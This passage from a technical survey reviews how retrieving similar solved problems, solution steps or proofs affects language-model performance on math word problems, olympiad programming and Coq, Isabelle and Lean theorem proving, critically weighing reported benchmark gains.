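The gain from training shrinks from 6.7 points to 1.6 as the solver grows. For the largest solvers, it comes almost entirely from the three collections whose stored solutions are bare equations, where it ranges from 1.4 to 5.6 points. On the three collections with solutions in words, the changes are +1.3, 0.0 and −0.5. Much of the benefit probably comes from solvers using examples of the same form as templates when they have to write an equation without any reasoning.

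Yang and colleagues also measured how much better a perfect retriever would do. On Math23k, they ranked examples by comparing their true equations with the query's. A 1.5-billion-parameter solver scored 68.2 percent with these examples, 66.6 with the trained retriever's and 58.7 with the untrained one's. Plain embeddings were therefore missing useful examples, even though the problem text contained nearly all the information needed to find them. In one query, a buyer spends 22 yuan on four books at 2.5 yuan each and an unknown number at 4 yuan each, and the solver must find that number. The untrained model returned other problems about books, with different equations, while the trained model returned problems with similar equations but different stories.

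Equation labels are available only for problems that a single equation solves, which excludes most olympiad problems. To avoid needing them, Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite 5,000 GSM8K problems with new stories and numbers but the same computational graph. With a 1-billion-parameter solver, the average on the four English collections rose from 33.7 to 37.1, compared with 39.2 for training on equation labels. They noticed that the rewritten problems often kept the original sentence structure, so the encoder may have learned to match sentence structure instead of the equation. Embedding models trained on reasoning data, such as ReasonEmbed, extend the approach to harder material.

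### Comparing the steps of draft solutions

GraphIC compares solutions instead of problems. Fu and colleagues published the final version in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference, in March 2026. For each stored problem, a language model rewrites the worked solution as a list of operations, such as add or divide, and their inputs. A parser turns the list into a thought graph, in which each node is an operation and arrows run from each operation to any that use its result. A new problem has no solution yet, so the solver drafts one, which goes through the same process.

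The similarity measure looks at which operations follow which. In its simplest form, each step i has a vector xᵢ, the embedding of its operation, and zᵢ is the sum of the vectors of the steps that feed directly into it. For an example's graph G, the method finds the matrix W of norm 1 that maximizes

A(W; G) = Σ zᵢᵀ W xᵢ

This matrix records the typical transitions in the example. The example's score for a query is A(W; G′), where W comes from the example and G′ is the graph of the query's draft.

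To apply this to the trains query, we can give each operation its own coordinate. A correct draft adds and then divides. The pump solution does the same, so it scores 1. In the average-speed solution, two divisions feed an addition, then that addition and a multiplication (2 × 300) feed a final division. Adding before dividing is only part of this pattern, so the score is 1/√6 = 0.41. The pump problem ranks first because the calculation does not use the story. The full version also passes information along several steps and back to the starting steps.

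The measure is asymmetric, which Fu and colleagues consider an advantage. If one problem contains another as a subproblem, the larger one's solution should help with the smaller one more than the reverse. But in the simple form, the asymmetry cannot change which examples the retriever selects, because the score is the cosine between the two graphs' transition patterns multiplied by a number that depends only on the query and so is the same for every candidate. The asymmetry should also have almost no effect on selection in the full version, because its restriction of W to a simpler form loses less than 0.1 percent of the maximum.

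Fu and colleagues support the case for asymmetry with an experiment on ten GSM8K problems, using each in turn as the example for the others. The results mostly reflect how hard each problem was, and for most pairs the choice of example made little difference. One problem's success rate stayed between 56% and 61% whichever example the solver was given, and another's stayed between 0% and 17%.

Fu and colleagues tested simpler versions of GraphIC, using Llama-3.1-8B and eight examples, to find out which parts matter. AQuA is the set of algebra questions used in the Auto-CoT study, and ProofWriter is a set of logic puzzles.

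| What the retriever compares | GSM8K | AQuA | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random examples) | 78.9 | 53.2 | 76.1 |
| Problem texts | 74.2 | 50.4 | 73.8 |
| Lists of operations, as text | 78.3 | 50.8 | 82.5 |
| Graphs of operations | 78.5 | 54.7 | 83.5 |
| Graphs, with the full measure | 80.0 | 57.5 | 84.3 |

On GSM8K, switching from problem texts to lists of operations accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 points gained. But that only brings the retriever back to about the level of random selection, and the full system beats random selection by 1.1 points, or by 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The problem-text baseline is also weak because it uses BERT without similarity training, so a modern embedding model might have closed part of the gap.

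The AQuA figures are less dependable. Removing only the links back to the starting steps cut the score from 57.5 to 49.2 percent, a difference of 21 out of 254 questions, and put it below the score for plain problem texts. Fu and colleagues also set the weight of these links separately for each dataset and solver.

On 500 problems from the hardest level of MATH, GraphIC scored 21.8 percent with Llama-3.1-8B and 61.2 percent with GPT-4o-mini. The best competing retriever scored 20.4 and 59.6 percent, or seven and eight fewer problems solved. The test did not include a comparison with randomly chosen examples or with no examples.

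### Searching again at every step

Two problems that differ in topic and overall method may still share a step. *BoostStep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the similarity between two problem texts is only 0.01, but the similarity between a step from each is 0.81. Both steps square an expression of the form x + 1/x. A search that compares whole problems would miss this match.

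To build the store, GPT-4o split worked solutions to MATH problems into steps, each with a single goal. For each step of a new problem, the solver writes a tentative version, and the retriever finds the most similar stored step. If the similarity reaches 0.7, the prompt shows the stored problem and its solution up to the matching step. The solver then writes its own step again.

BoostStep compares steps by TF-IDF, a word-matching method much like BM25, rather than by embeddings. TF-IDF encodes no mathematical knowledge, so any improvement must come from what the retriever compares and when.

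| Solver and test | Zero-shot | Four similar problems | BoostStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, average of seven tests | 66.0 | 67.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o, OlympiadBench | 40.6 | 39.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, average of seven tests | 73.6 | 73.8 | 75.8 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 43.3 | 38.9 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 82.2 |

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025. Zhang and colleagues ran the 30 AIME questions three times, for a total of 90 answers. DeepSeek-R1 got two more right with single steps and nine fewer with whole problems. Both differences were the same on the 2023 questions. The evidence that whole problems hurt this model is therefore stronger than the evidence that single steps helped it.

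The tentative step seems essential. GPT-4o scored 63.0 percent on the AMC 12, an American high-school competition, when the retriever searched with the tentative step. It scored 57.2 when the retriever used the previous step and 56.5 when it used the whole solution so far. All three versions solve the problem one step at a time, so working step by step can't explain the difference. It could explain part of the gain over the zero-shot score of 53.6, because Zhang and colleagues do not report a version that works step by step without examples.

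### Training on whether the example helped

The retrievers described so far depend on their designers' idea of what makes two problems alike. *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning* (2021) instead proposed training the retriever on scores from a language model, which measure how well each stored example works as a prompt.

Wang, Yang and Wei (2023), in *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models*, developed the idea into a system called LLM-R. For a training question x with known answer y, BM25 proposes candidate examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). LLaMA-7B then ranks them by

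log p(y | x, xᵢ, yᵢ)

which is higher when the example makes the correct answer more probable. A second network, the reward model, reads the question, its answer and an example together and gives them a score s. It learns to score a top-ranked example (x⁺, y⁺) above several bottom-ranked ones (x⁻, y⁻) by minimizing

−log [ exp s(x, y, x⁺, y⁺) / (exp s(x, y, x⁺, y⁺) + Σ exp s(x, y, x⁻, y⁻)) ]

Finally, an embedding model learns to reproduce these scores without seeing y, since a new question has no known answer. The improved retriever can then retrieve candidates for another round.

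This signal rewards copying as well as method transfer. If y is only a final answer, the 300-litre pump problem could make "2" more probable for the trains query because the prompt contains a 2. The 450-litre version would rank high only if its steps helped.

On 30 language tasks, LLaMA-7B averaged 57.9 with random examples, 62.1 with examples chosen by Sentence-BERT and 66.5 with examples chosen by LLM-R. None of the tasks was multi-step mathematics. More than half of the gain over Sentence-BERT came from five datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another, where the score rose from 57.5 to 72.5. On commonsense reasoning it rose only from 79.3 to 80.4. Wang and colleagues found that the top examples often resembled the question in form or had the same answer label. With GPT-3.5 as the solver, LLM-R beat BM25 by 0.4 points.

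Scarlatos and Lan (2023), in *RetICL*, applied solver feedback to mathematics. Their retriever picks two examples in turn, so the second choice can depend on the first. A small network reads the Sentence-BERT embeddings of the problem and of any example already chosen, and it scores every remaining example. Codex, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 generation, then attempts the problem, and the retriever earns the reward

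R = ½ c + ½ (2 P^(1/n) − 1)

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and P is the probability that Codex assigned to its own solution of n tokens, so P^(1/n) is a kind of average probability per token. If it is 0.9, a correct solution gets a reward of 0.9 and a wrong one gets −0.1. If it is 0.5, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. The penalty for a wrong solution is smaller when Codex gave it a higher probability because, Scarlatos and Lan suggest, the reasoning may be sound apart from a small slip. Reinforcement learning then makes choices with high rewards more likely.

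| Examples | TabMWP (problems with tables) | GSM8K | QASC (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.0 | 57.2 | 70.4 |
| Nearest by Sentence-BERT | 89.0 | 59.7 | 62.0 |
| RetICL | 88.6 | 66.1 | 76.1 |

Plain embeddings did as well as RetICL on TabMWP, where many problems differ only in names and numbers. On QASC, plain embeddings did worse than random selection because Codex sometimes copied the answer to a similar question.

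The improvement on GSM8K does not seem to come from matching methods. RetICL used only 97 different examples for the whole test set, while Sentence-BERT used 1,883. One simplified version ended up using only three examples and scored 66.3 percent. Three examples cannot match the methods of 1,319 problems, so the retriever must have found examples that suit almost any GSM8K problem. Scarlatos and Lan observed that it tended to pick examples with long solutions of many steps.

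They also report that 98 percent of GSM8K problems have at least one helpful example among 100 candidates, and conclude that selection could be much better. But a problem counts toward the 98 percent if any of 100 prompts leads to the right answer, so some of the successes are probably luck.

Another weakness of LLM-R is that it rates examples one at a time but puts eight in the prompt. *Large Language Models Know What Makes Exemplary Contexts* (2024) criticizes this mismatch because examples influence one another. *Learning to Retrieve Iteratively for In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a retriever that adds examples one by one, as RetICL does, but reports results only for translating sentences into formal code. Training on solver feedback also requires a lot of computation. RetICL needed up to 250,000 solver attempts for a single training run.

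### Guessing the method of an unsolved problem

A language model can read a stored problem's method from its solution, but it has to guess the method for a new problem. In Skill-KNN the model guesses a description, in GraphIC a whole solution, and in BoostStep the next step. The encoder that Yang and colleagues trained also relies on a prediction, because its embedding has to reflect the equation before the problem is solved. The approach is circular because finding an example that shows the method requires first guessing the method. The guess is most likely to be wrong when the solver does not know how to begin, which is when a good example would help most.

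A wrong guess can also reinforce the solver's mistake. Suppose the draft for the trains query works out the average speed of 72 km/h and divides 300 by it. Under GraphIC's simple measure, the average-speed problem now scores 2.45 and the pump problem scores 1, so the solver would receive an example of the method it had wrongly chosen.

To illustrate the effect on p with invented figures, suppose the retriever finds a same-method problem 80 percent of the time when the draft has the right method and 10 percent of the time otherwise. If 90 percent of drafts have the right method, p is 0.73. If only 20 percent do on harder problems, p falls to 0.24 there, and in two-thirds of those successful retrievals the solver had already found the method. For problems where the draft lacks the right method, p is only 0.1.

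The study by An and colleagues contains some evidence of this. They compared Skill-KNN with a retriever that could see the correct SQL for the new question. On Spider, where solvers got about three-quarters of the questions right, skill descriptions closed between 58 and 88 percent of the gap between plain Sentence-BERT and this ideal retriever, depending on the solver. On BIRD, where solvers got about 40 percent right, the descriptions closed at most 18 percent of the gap. BIRD also has larger databases and needs outside knowledge, and the ideal retriever used a different embedding model, so the difficulty of guessing the skills may explain only part of the difference.

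A failed draft solution can still be useful for retrieval, because a solver may set a problem up with the right sequence of operations and then make an arithmetic error. Li and Mooney's smallest model chose better examples using its own attempted programs than using the problem statements, although almost all of its attempts failed.

Fu and colleagues tested the reply by looking only at problems with wrong drafts. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B solved 43.1 percent of these problems with GraphIC's examples and 38.6 percent with the most complex solutions in the store, which are chosen without a draft. The difference is about 14 problems out of 311. On ProofWriter, the figures were 70.1 and 54.0 percent, a difference of 14 problems out of 87. Even wrong drafts therefore seem to improve retrieval, though on GSM8K the model solved nearly as many problems without them.

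These results do not show whether the drafts used the wrong method or made a mistake in applying the right one. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare wrong solutions with correct ones, and it traced 91.3 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and up to 99.2 percent of GPT-4o's to a particular step rather than the overall approach. If that is right, most drafts on such problems are good enough to search with, but the solver already has the method and the retrieved example mainly helps it apply that method. The case for searching with drafts is much weaker when the main difficulty is finding the idea, because the draft may contain nothing that points to it.

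Recognizing a shared method can take a lot of reasoning. In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), language models had to pick the one of ten competition problems that used the same technique as a given problem. One model's reasoning hit the length limit in 63.3 percent of cases, presumably because it had started solving the problems. The researchers then tried a prompt that told the model to name each technique in a short phrase without solving the problems.

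A system could also check a proposed method before searching with it. *From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) describes training data for a model that scores strategies. Each problem comes with a sound strategy, taken from a detailed solution, and a plausible one with a serious flaw, such as an unsuitable theorem or a missing step. Such a model could reject bad guesses before the search, but for a new problem it would have to detect flaws without a solution to compare against.

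## Evidence from executed code and machine-checked proofs

In MathNet-RAG, the solvers' scores depended heavily on who graded the work. Programs and formal proofs avoid this problem because a competition program passes or fails its hidden tests, and a proof in a formal language passes or fails a checking program. They also usually have no short final answer that a solver could copy from an example.

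A stored formal proof also records its tactics, the named commands that carry out steps such as splitting a claim into cases or rewriting it with an earlier result. Researchers can therefore compare two proofs step by step to see whether a new one repeats an old one. They need to make this comparison because a checker accepts a copied proof if it also proves the new theorem.

### Olympiad programming problems

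For *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024) collected 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), each with 10 to 17 hidden tests and an official explanation of the solution. For each problem, they used BM25 to search the other 306, which were stored with their explanations and code. BM25 is a lexical retrieval method, so the results are not direct evidence about sentence embeddings.

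The solver first wrote a draft solution, used only for the search. BM25 then ranked the stored problems against the new problem's description and the draft together. For comparison, Shi and colleagues retrieved chapters from a programming textbook. They also tried Reflexion, a self-correction method in which the model receives its program's results on the published sample tests, writes down what went wrong and tries again, up to three times. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

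| What the solver received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot) | 0.59 | 8.70 |
| Self-correction | 0.97 | 12.38 |
| Textbook chapter | 2.04 | 10.26 |
| Similar solved problems | 5.49 | 14.33 |
| Similar solved problems and textbook chapter | 6.76 | 12.54 |
| Similar solved problems and self-correction | 8.79 | 20.20 |

Solved problems helped both models more than the textbook did. With GPT-4, retrieval and self-correction seem to have fixed different failures, since retrieval solved only 45.9 percent of the problems that self-correction newly solved.

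These scores are out of date. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that its reasoning models had solved all 12 problems of the ICPC World Finals, the leading university programming contest, and the models of late 2026 are even stronger. The study is still useful because it shows how retrieval helped a solver that failed on most of the problems.

### What the draft and the examples contributed

USACO problems are told as stories that seldom name an algorithm. As in AlgoSimBench, an attempted solution can supply the name, such as "Dijkstra" for a shortest-path algorithm. GPT-4 solved 13.36 percent of the problems when BM25 searched with the description alone, 14.33 percent when the query included draft code, and 14.98 percent when it also included an explanation in English. Adding both the code and the explanation therefore helped GPT-4 solve about five more of the 307 problems. Searching with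 the description alone accounted for most of the gain over the zero-shot score of 8.70 percent. Searching with attempted solutions helped more in AlgoSimBench.

GPT-4 did best with two examples, solving 14.33 percent of the problems, compared with 13.03 percent with one, 13.11 with three and 12.38 with four. Lower-ranked problems are probably less relevant, and each one makes the prompt much longer, since the official explanation alone averages about 1,100 words. Shi and colleagues blame long prompts for a similar drop when they added a textbook chapter to the solved problems. The differences amount to a few problems, and Shi and colleagues chose the number of examples using the same 307 problems that they used for the final score, which may make that score slightly too high.

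The gains were concentrated in the easier tiers. These are GPT-4's scores in percent:

| Tier | Problems | Zero-shot | Similar solved problems | With self-correction as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | 123 | 19.11 | 26.22 | 35.77 |
| Silver | 100 | 3.10 | 9.5 | 14.0 |
| Gold | 63 | 0.16 | 3.6 | 6.35 |
| Platinum | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the gold tier, the best result corresponds to four solved problems, compared with three for self-correction without any examples. At the platinum tier, no method solved any problems. The store held only 20 other platinum problems for any query, and GPT-4's drafts on these problems probably rarely contained the right algorithm for BM25 to match, so both p and g may have been low.

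The solver used the stored solutions. When Shi and colleagues removed them and left only the problem descriptions, 3.18 percent of the "maximum performance" remained. They presumably mean 3.18 percent of the gain from retrieval, because GPT-4's zero-shot score is already 61 percent of its score with retrieval.

The retrieved problems sometimes gave GPT-4 something other than the idea for a solution. In one case, its zero-shot program already used Dijkstra's algorithm but packed everything into one function and contained several small bugs. After seeing another problem solved with the same algorithm, GPT-4 borrowed the structure of that code and solved the new problem. In another case, both problems were about strings of brackets, and the example showed how to process them. For one third of the newly solved problems, at least one retrieved problem had the same story setting as the new one,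 although the algorithms could differ greatly.

Human hints helped GPT-4 more than examples did on a small set of problems it had failed to solve. Shi and colleagues picked 15 problems that neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 had solved with any of these methods, and gave human tutors the official solutions. The tutors were not allowed to name the correct algorithm or point to the faulty line, but they could mention a general concept, work through a sample input, or tell the model that its approach was wrong. GPT-4 then solved 13 of the 15, while GPT-3.5 solved none. Thirteen of the 15 problems were from the bronze tier, so the result is little evidence about hard problems, and the model could write up to five programs in each of three attempts. Still, a tutor could respond to the model's particular mistake, which a stored solution to another problem cannot do.

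*Beyond the Surface* (2025) also finds that the benefit depends on difficulty. On easy competition problems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did worse with any kind of retrieved or random example than with none. On hard ones, BM25 and general-purpose embeddings helped little or not at all, but a retriever trained to match solution logic raised the share solved to 16.67 percent with GPT-4o and 11.11 percent with GPT-3.5. These are exactly a sixth and a ninth, which suggests the hard set was small.

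The best retrieval method may also depend on the subject. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) compares BM25, a keyword search method, with embeddings for retrieving short reasoning hints. BM25 did better in mathematics, where formulas and theorem names are useful search terms, and embeddings did better in competitive programming, where problems with different stories can require the same algorithm.

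### Repeating recorded tactics in Coq

Coq, now called Rocq, is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. At each point in a proof, it displays a proof state, which lists the goals still to prove and the available assumptions. Each tactic changes the state, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

*Tactic Learning and Proving for the Coq Proof Assistant* (Blaauwbroek, Urban and Geuvers, 2020) describes a system, later called Tactician, that reuses old tactics without a language model. It records every tactic in existing proofs along with the state it was applied to. For a new state, it finds the most similar recorded states and tries their tactics, continuing from each resulting state until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

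Tactician describes a state by the names in it and the pairs of neighbouring names. For the equation (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), these include "plus", "x" and the pair "plus, x". The similarity of two states is

Σ log(N / nₓ) over shared features / Σ log(N / nₓ) over all features of either state

where N is the size of the database and nₓ is the number of times feature x occurs in it. As in BM25, rare names count for more. This is nearest-neighbour retrieval, but it returns single steps instead of whole solutions, and Tactician runs each step exactly as recorded.

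With 40 seconds per lemma, the best configuration proved 34.0 percent of the 10,416 lemmas in Coq's standard library, and all the configurations together proved 39.3 percent. For each lemma, the system could use only earlier proofs from the same file and proofs from its dependencies. Blaauwbroek and colleagues calculate that even a perfect predictor could choose the right tactic only 77 percent of the time, because the remaining steps use exact tactics that do not appear in the database of earlier proofs.

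Repeating earlier proof steps is thus enough to prove many theorems. *Online Machine Learning Techniques for Coq* (2021) reports that running a second prediction method alongside the nearest-neighbour search raised Tactician's success rate from 33.7 to 40.4 percent.

### Retrieving whole proofs at every step

Thompson, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Rango*, added a language model that can adapt the retrieved steps. Before each tactic, Rango searches the earlier proofs in the same file and the files it depends on. A stored proof P is relevant to the current state s if any state sᵢ within it is similar:

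relevance(P) = max similarity(s, sᵢ)

Rango uses BM25 to measure similarity, treating the names in each state as words. It puts the most relevant proofs in the prompt, along with the statements of potentially useful lemmas, and the model writes one tactic. Coq runs the tactic, and Rango searches again with the new state. The examples can therefore change partway through a proof, much as they do in BoostStep.

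The model is a version of DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters. Thompson and colleagues fine-tuned it on proofs from 2,208 other repositories, with retrieved proofs in the training prompts, so it was trained to use examples. To measure how much each kind of retrieval contributed, they trained a separate version without that kind and tested all versions on the same 500 theorems.

| Version | Theorems proved (%) |
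|---|---|
| Full system | 30.0 |
| Without lemma statements | 29.0 |
| Without similar proofs | 20.4 |
| Without either | 18.6 |

Similar proofs accounted for 48 of the 150 theorems that the full system proved. This effect is far larger than in most of the mathematics experiments, and errors by an answer-reading program or human grader can't explain it. On the full benchmark of 10,396 theorems, Rango proved 32.0 percent and Tactician 24.8 percent.

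When Thompson and colleagues replaced BM25 in the same system with cosine similarity between vectors from CodeBERT, a 125-million-parameter model for code, the success rate fell from 32.0 to 22.0 percent. That is close to the 20.4 percent achieved without similar proofs, although the latter figure comes from the smaller sample. CodeBERT was not trained to recognize useful proofs, and its vectors may suit cosine comparison as poorly as BERT's did before Sentence-BERT. The result is evidence against using an encoder not trained for this purpose, but it does not show how the embedding models of 2026 would perform.

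### Training embeddings on proofs

Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues (2025), in *RocqStar*, tested the assumption that theorems with similar statements have similar proofs. For all 1,855,701 pairs of theorems in one Coq project, they compared the BM25 similarity of the statements with the distance between the proofs, which counts the tactics that must be inserted, deleted or changed to turn one proof into the other. The correlation was −0.154, which has the expected sign but is very weak. It may understate how useful the statements are for retrieval, because most pairs are unrelated and a retriever only needs its first few results to be right.

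They then trained CodeBERT with a contrastive loss, treating two statements as a match if their proofs were close. The encoder receives only the statement, so it has to predict what the proof will look like. For each of 300 test theorems, a language model received seven theorems from the same file, with their proofs, and had 12 attempts. The table shows the percentage of theorems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet proved, by the length of the human proof.

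| Tactics in the human proof | Chosen by shared words | Chosen by untrained embeddings | Chosen by trained embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 58 | 57 | 61 |
| 5 to 8 | 28 | 30 | 36 |
| 9 to 20 | 16 | 16 | 21 |

GPT-4o showed the same pattern, with its largest gain over retrieval by shared words in the middle group, at 7 points. Kozyrev and colleagues explain that similar statements usually have similar proofs when the proofs are short, and that a long proof rarely has a close match in the file. The standard deviations are 3 to 5 points, so the gains for the shortest and longest proofs could be due to chance.

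Here the untrained embeddings were about as good as word matching, whereas in Rango they were much worse. This may be because Kozyrev and colleagues took all seven examples from the theorem's own file, where even a poor choice is likely to be relevant.

Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *PROMISE*, go further and remove the names from the retrieved steps. PROMISE works on seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness in the proof assistant Isabelle. It searches earlier proofs for states that changed in similar ways and shows the model templates such as "split into cases, then simplify with a definition". The model must choose the definition itself. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PROMISE proved 77 of 100 easier theorems and 36 of 100 harder ones, compared with 57 and 21 for a version of Rango rebuilt for Isabelle. With GPT-4.1, Rango proved 35 of the harder theorems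 and PROMISE proved 33. The two systems also search for proofs differently, and Ahn and colleagues did not test PROMISE without its templates, so the templates may not be responsible for the improvement.

### Repetition within one project

Much of Rango's success seems to come from reusing nearly identical proofs from the same project. Thompson and colleagues give an example from CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof of correctness. Rango had to prove that if one mapping takes a value in memory to a second value and another takes the second to a third, the combined mapping takes the first to the third. It retrieved the proof of a theorem that makes the same claim for ordinary values and whose name differs by three letters. Rango's own proof began the same way, by examining the cases of both assumptions, and finished by citing the retrieved theorem as a lemma.

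Similarity search was hardly needed to find such proofs. When Thompson and colleagues replaced all retrieval with the lines just before the theorem in its file, the success rate was 31.3 percent, against 32.0 for Rango. On two projects that began after the model's original training data ended, the rates were 29.9 and 30.1 percent. Neighbouring theorems often have related proofs, so position in the file is a good guide to which proofs to retrieve. Alternating between the two methods gave 33.5 percent on the main benchmark, so similarity search finds some useful proofs elsewhere in the project. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) likewise reports that the surrounding file and its dependencies significantly help language models write proofs.

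In another experiment, Thompson and colleagues trained new versions on other files from the test projects. The version without similar proofs improved from 22.2 to 28.0 percent, while the full system improved less, from 32.0 to 36.8 percent. A model can therefore learn some of what retrieval supplies, such as local lemmas and proof style, from the project's other files.

The proofs were also short. Human proofs averaged four tactics for the 1,252 theorems that Rango, Tactician and a third system all proved. All three systems succeeded much less often on theorems with longer human proofs.

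The repeated proofs differ in names and cases, so adapting them is method transfer, though in a narrow sense. It is closer to solving a train problem with new numbers than to recognizing that the pump problem has the same structure. This kind of reuse is still valuable for verifying software, but it offers less to someone starting on unfamiliar material. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) observes that comparable proofs are often missing when developers add a new module to seL4, and that poor retrieval can then make the generated proofs worse.

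### A test in Lean without near-duplicates

Many systems for Lean, another proof assistant, retrieve the statements of lemmas that a proof could cite. *REAL-Prover* (2025) and *LeanSearch v2* (2026) both report that this helps, but a lemma statement provides a fact to use without showing how to prove anything. *ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of complete proofs.

Their solver was Qwen3.5-397B, an open model. It first attempted 9,584 theorems from Lean Workbook, a collection of mostly competition-style algebra and inequalities. The 5,546 proofs that Lean accepted became the store. For each new theorem, the solver received the eight stored theorems whose statements were closest to its own by embedding, along with their proofs, and had one attempt to prove the new one.

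Near-duplicates were very common in this collection. Ye and colleagues had already removed almost half of the verified theorems as repeats. They then asked five Claude models to compare each of 1,000 test theorems with its 64 nearest neighbours in the store. Each model was to flag a theorem if a neighbour was the same problem with new names or constants, or if the neighbour's proof would work when copied. The team dropped the 256 theorems that at least two models flagged and tested the other 744 three times.

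| What the solver received | Theorems proved (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot) | 49.5 |
| Eight random proofs | 49.6 |
| Eight retrieved proofs, from a store of 1,000 | 52.8 |
| Eight retrieved proofs, from the full store | 53.4 |
| Sixty-four retrieved proofs, from the full store | 54.8 |

The result with random proofs rules out format as the cause of the 3.9-point gain with eight retrieved proofs. The solver had written the stored proofs itself, so they contained only methods it could already use, but they may have helped it choose among those methods.

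One of the theorems is that |x(x − 1)(x⁶ + 2x⁴ + 3x² + 4)| < 5/2 for x between 0 and 1. One retrieved proof shows that x − x² is at most 1/4 by giving Lean the hint that (x − 1/2)² cannot be negative. The solver carried this small technique over to its own proof, after first showing that the product is never positive, which the retrieved proof does not do. In three attempts under each condition, the solver proved the theorem twice with retrieved proofs, once with random proofs and never without examples.

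Ye and colleagues also count 351 cases in which the solver succeeded with retrieved proofs and failed without examples in the matching run. In 322 of them (91.7 percent), the new proof did not repeat any of the eight examples word for word. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. Over 2,232 attempts, a gain of 3.9 points is only about 87 proofs, so the solver must also have failed with retrieved proofs and succeeded without them in about 264 cases. Many of the changes in both directions were probably luck. But subtracting all 29 word-for-word copies from the 87 still leaves a gain of about 2.6 points.

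This is the best evidence from formal proofs that retrieval by embedding can transfer a technique between different problems, though the effect is much smaller than Rango's. The screening was imperfect, since one model had flagged 120 of the 744 theorems, and inequalities in Lean can often be proved with the same few hints.

Examples can also do harm. *ProofBridge* (2025) translates ordinary written proofs into Lean. With random examples, the share of a small model's output that Lean accepted rose from 75.0 to 93.9 percent, but the share that also had the right meaning fell from 40.2 to 31.6 percent. With examples retrieved by embedding, that second share was still only 32.4 percent. Fine-tuning the model with relevant proofs in its input raised it by 22.6 points, compared with 2.1 points for fine-tuning without them. Rango's model was also trained with retrieved proofs, which may be another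 reason for its large gain.

### Retrieval or another attempt

A proof checker makes extra attempts especially useful, because it identifies a correct proof without a vote. Studies of LEGO-Prover, an earlier system for Isabelle, show how this can change a comparison between methods. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas it has proved and retrieves them by embedding for later problems. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, found that it sometimes copied a retrieved lemma into a proof, but they found no lemma copied into the proofs of two different problems. On a tenth of a standard test set, it proved 29.2 percent of the theorems with GPT-4o, against 25.0 percent for a simpler method with the same number of attempts. But each of its attempts cost about six times as much, and at equal cost it proved 22.2 percent. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) reports that the system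 did about as well when it could not share lemmas between problems.

Ye and colleagues gave every condition one attempt, so their comparison is fair in that respect, but they did not test a second attempt without examples. Its effect can be roughly estimated from their figures. If the roughly 264 cases that only the zero-shot attempt solved were mostly luck, a second zero-shot attempt should solve about as many of the cases the first one failed. That would add around 12 points, about three times the gain from eight retrieved proofs.

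## Reasoning models, stored experience and open problems

A reasoning model makes something like these extra attempts within a single answer, because in a long chain of reasoning it can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. A retrieved example then helps only if it adds something the model would not have found this way and doesn't steer it away from a good approach.

### Worked examples for reasoning models

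The team that built DeepSeek-R1 evaluated it without examples in 2025. According to *From Harm to Help*, the team was concerned that standard worked examples might lower reasoning models' scores, and OpenAI advised against using chain-of-thought prompts with its own reasoning models. The BoostStep experiments are consistent with this concern, since DeepSeek-R1 did worse with similar problems in its prompt.

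The examples could be at fault, because most of those used in benchmarks date from weaker models and have short solutions. *From Harm to Help* describes a test with better ones, drawn from a store of 114,000 questions in mathematics, science, code and puzzles with high-quality solutions. The retriever picked the stored questions whose embeddings were closest to the new question's. The examples contained long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The models tested were three small Qwen3 models and two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

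All five models did worse with examples, and each added example made the loss larger. On AIME 2025, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percent, and three lowered it by as much as 35 percent. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the losses were 1 to 5 percent with one example and 4 to 8 percent with three. The two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also lost accuracy, so an unfamiliar style of writing can't be the whole explanation.

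The researchers identify two causes. One is that a solver mistakes a similar problem for the same one and copies its steps. In their example, the new problem is about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The retrieved problem uses the same digits to make two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference, and its solution splits the digits into two groups. The solver copied the split and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18.

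This is a poor illustration, because the conclusion is correct. Divisibility by 11 requires the difference between the two sums to be a multiple of 11. The sums total 36, so their difference is even and must be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need four different digits that add up to 7, but the smallest possible total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. The difference is therefore 0, and each sum is 18. The solver may have skipped this argument, but the copied step did not cause an error.

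The other cause is a failure to adapt the method, and its illustration is more convincing. Eight people choose seats from a row of 16 chairs so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The retrieved solution lists the pairs of neighbours that its problem forbids. The solver should have adapted this to forbid any three occupied chairs in a row, but it forbade any two, as in the retrieved solution. That leaves 9 possible sets of chairs instead of the correct 2,907.

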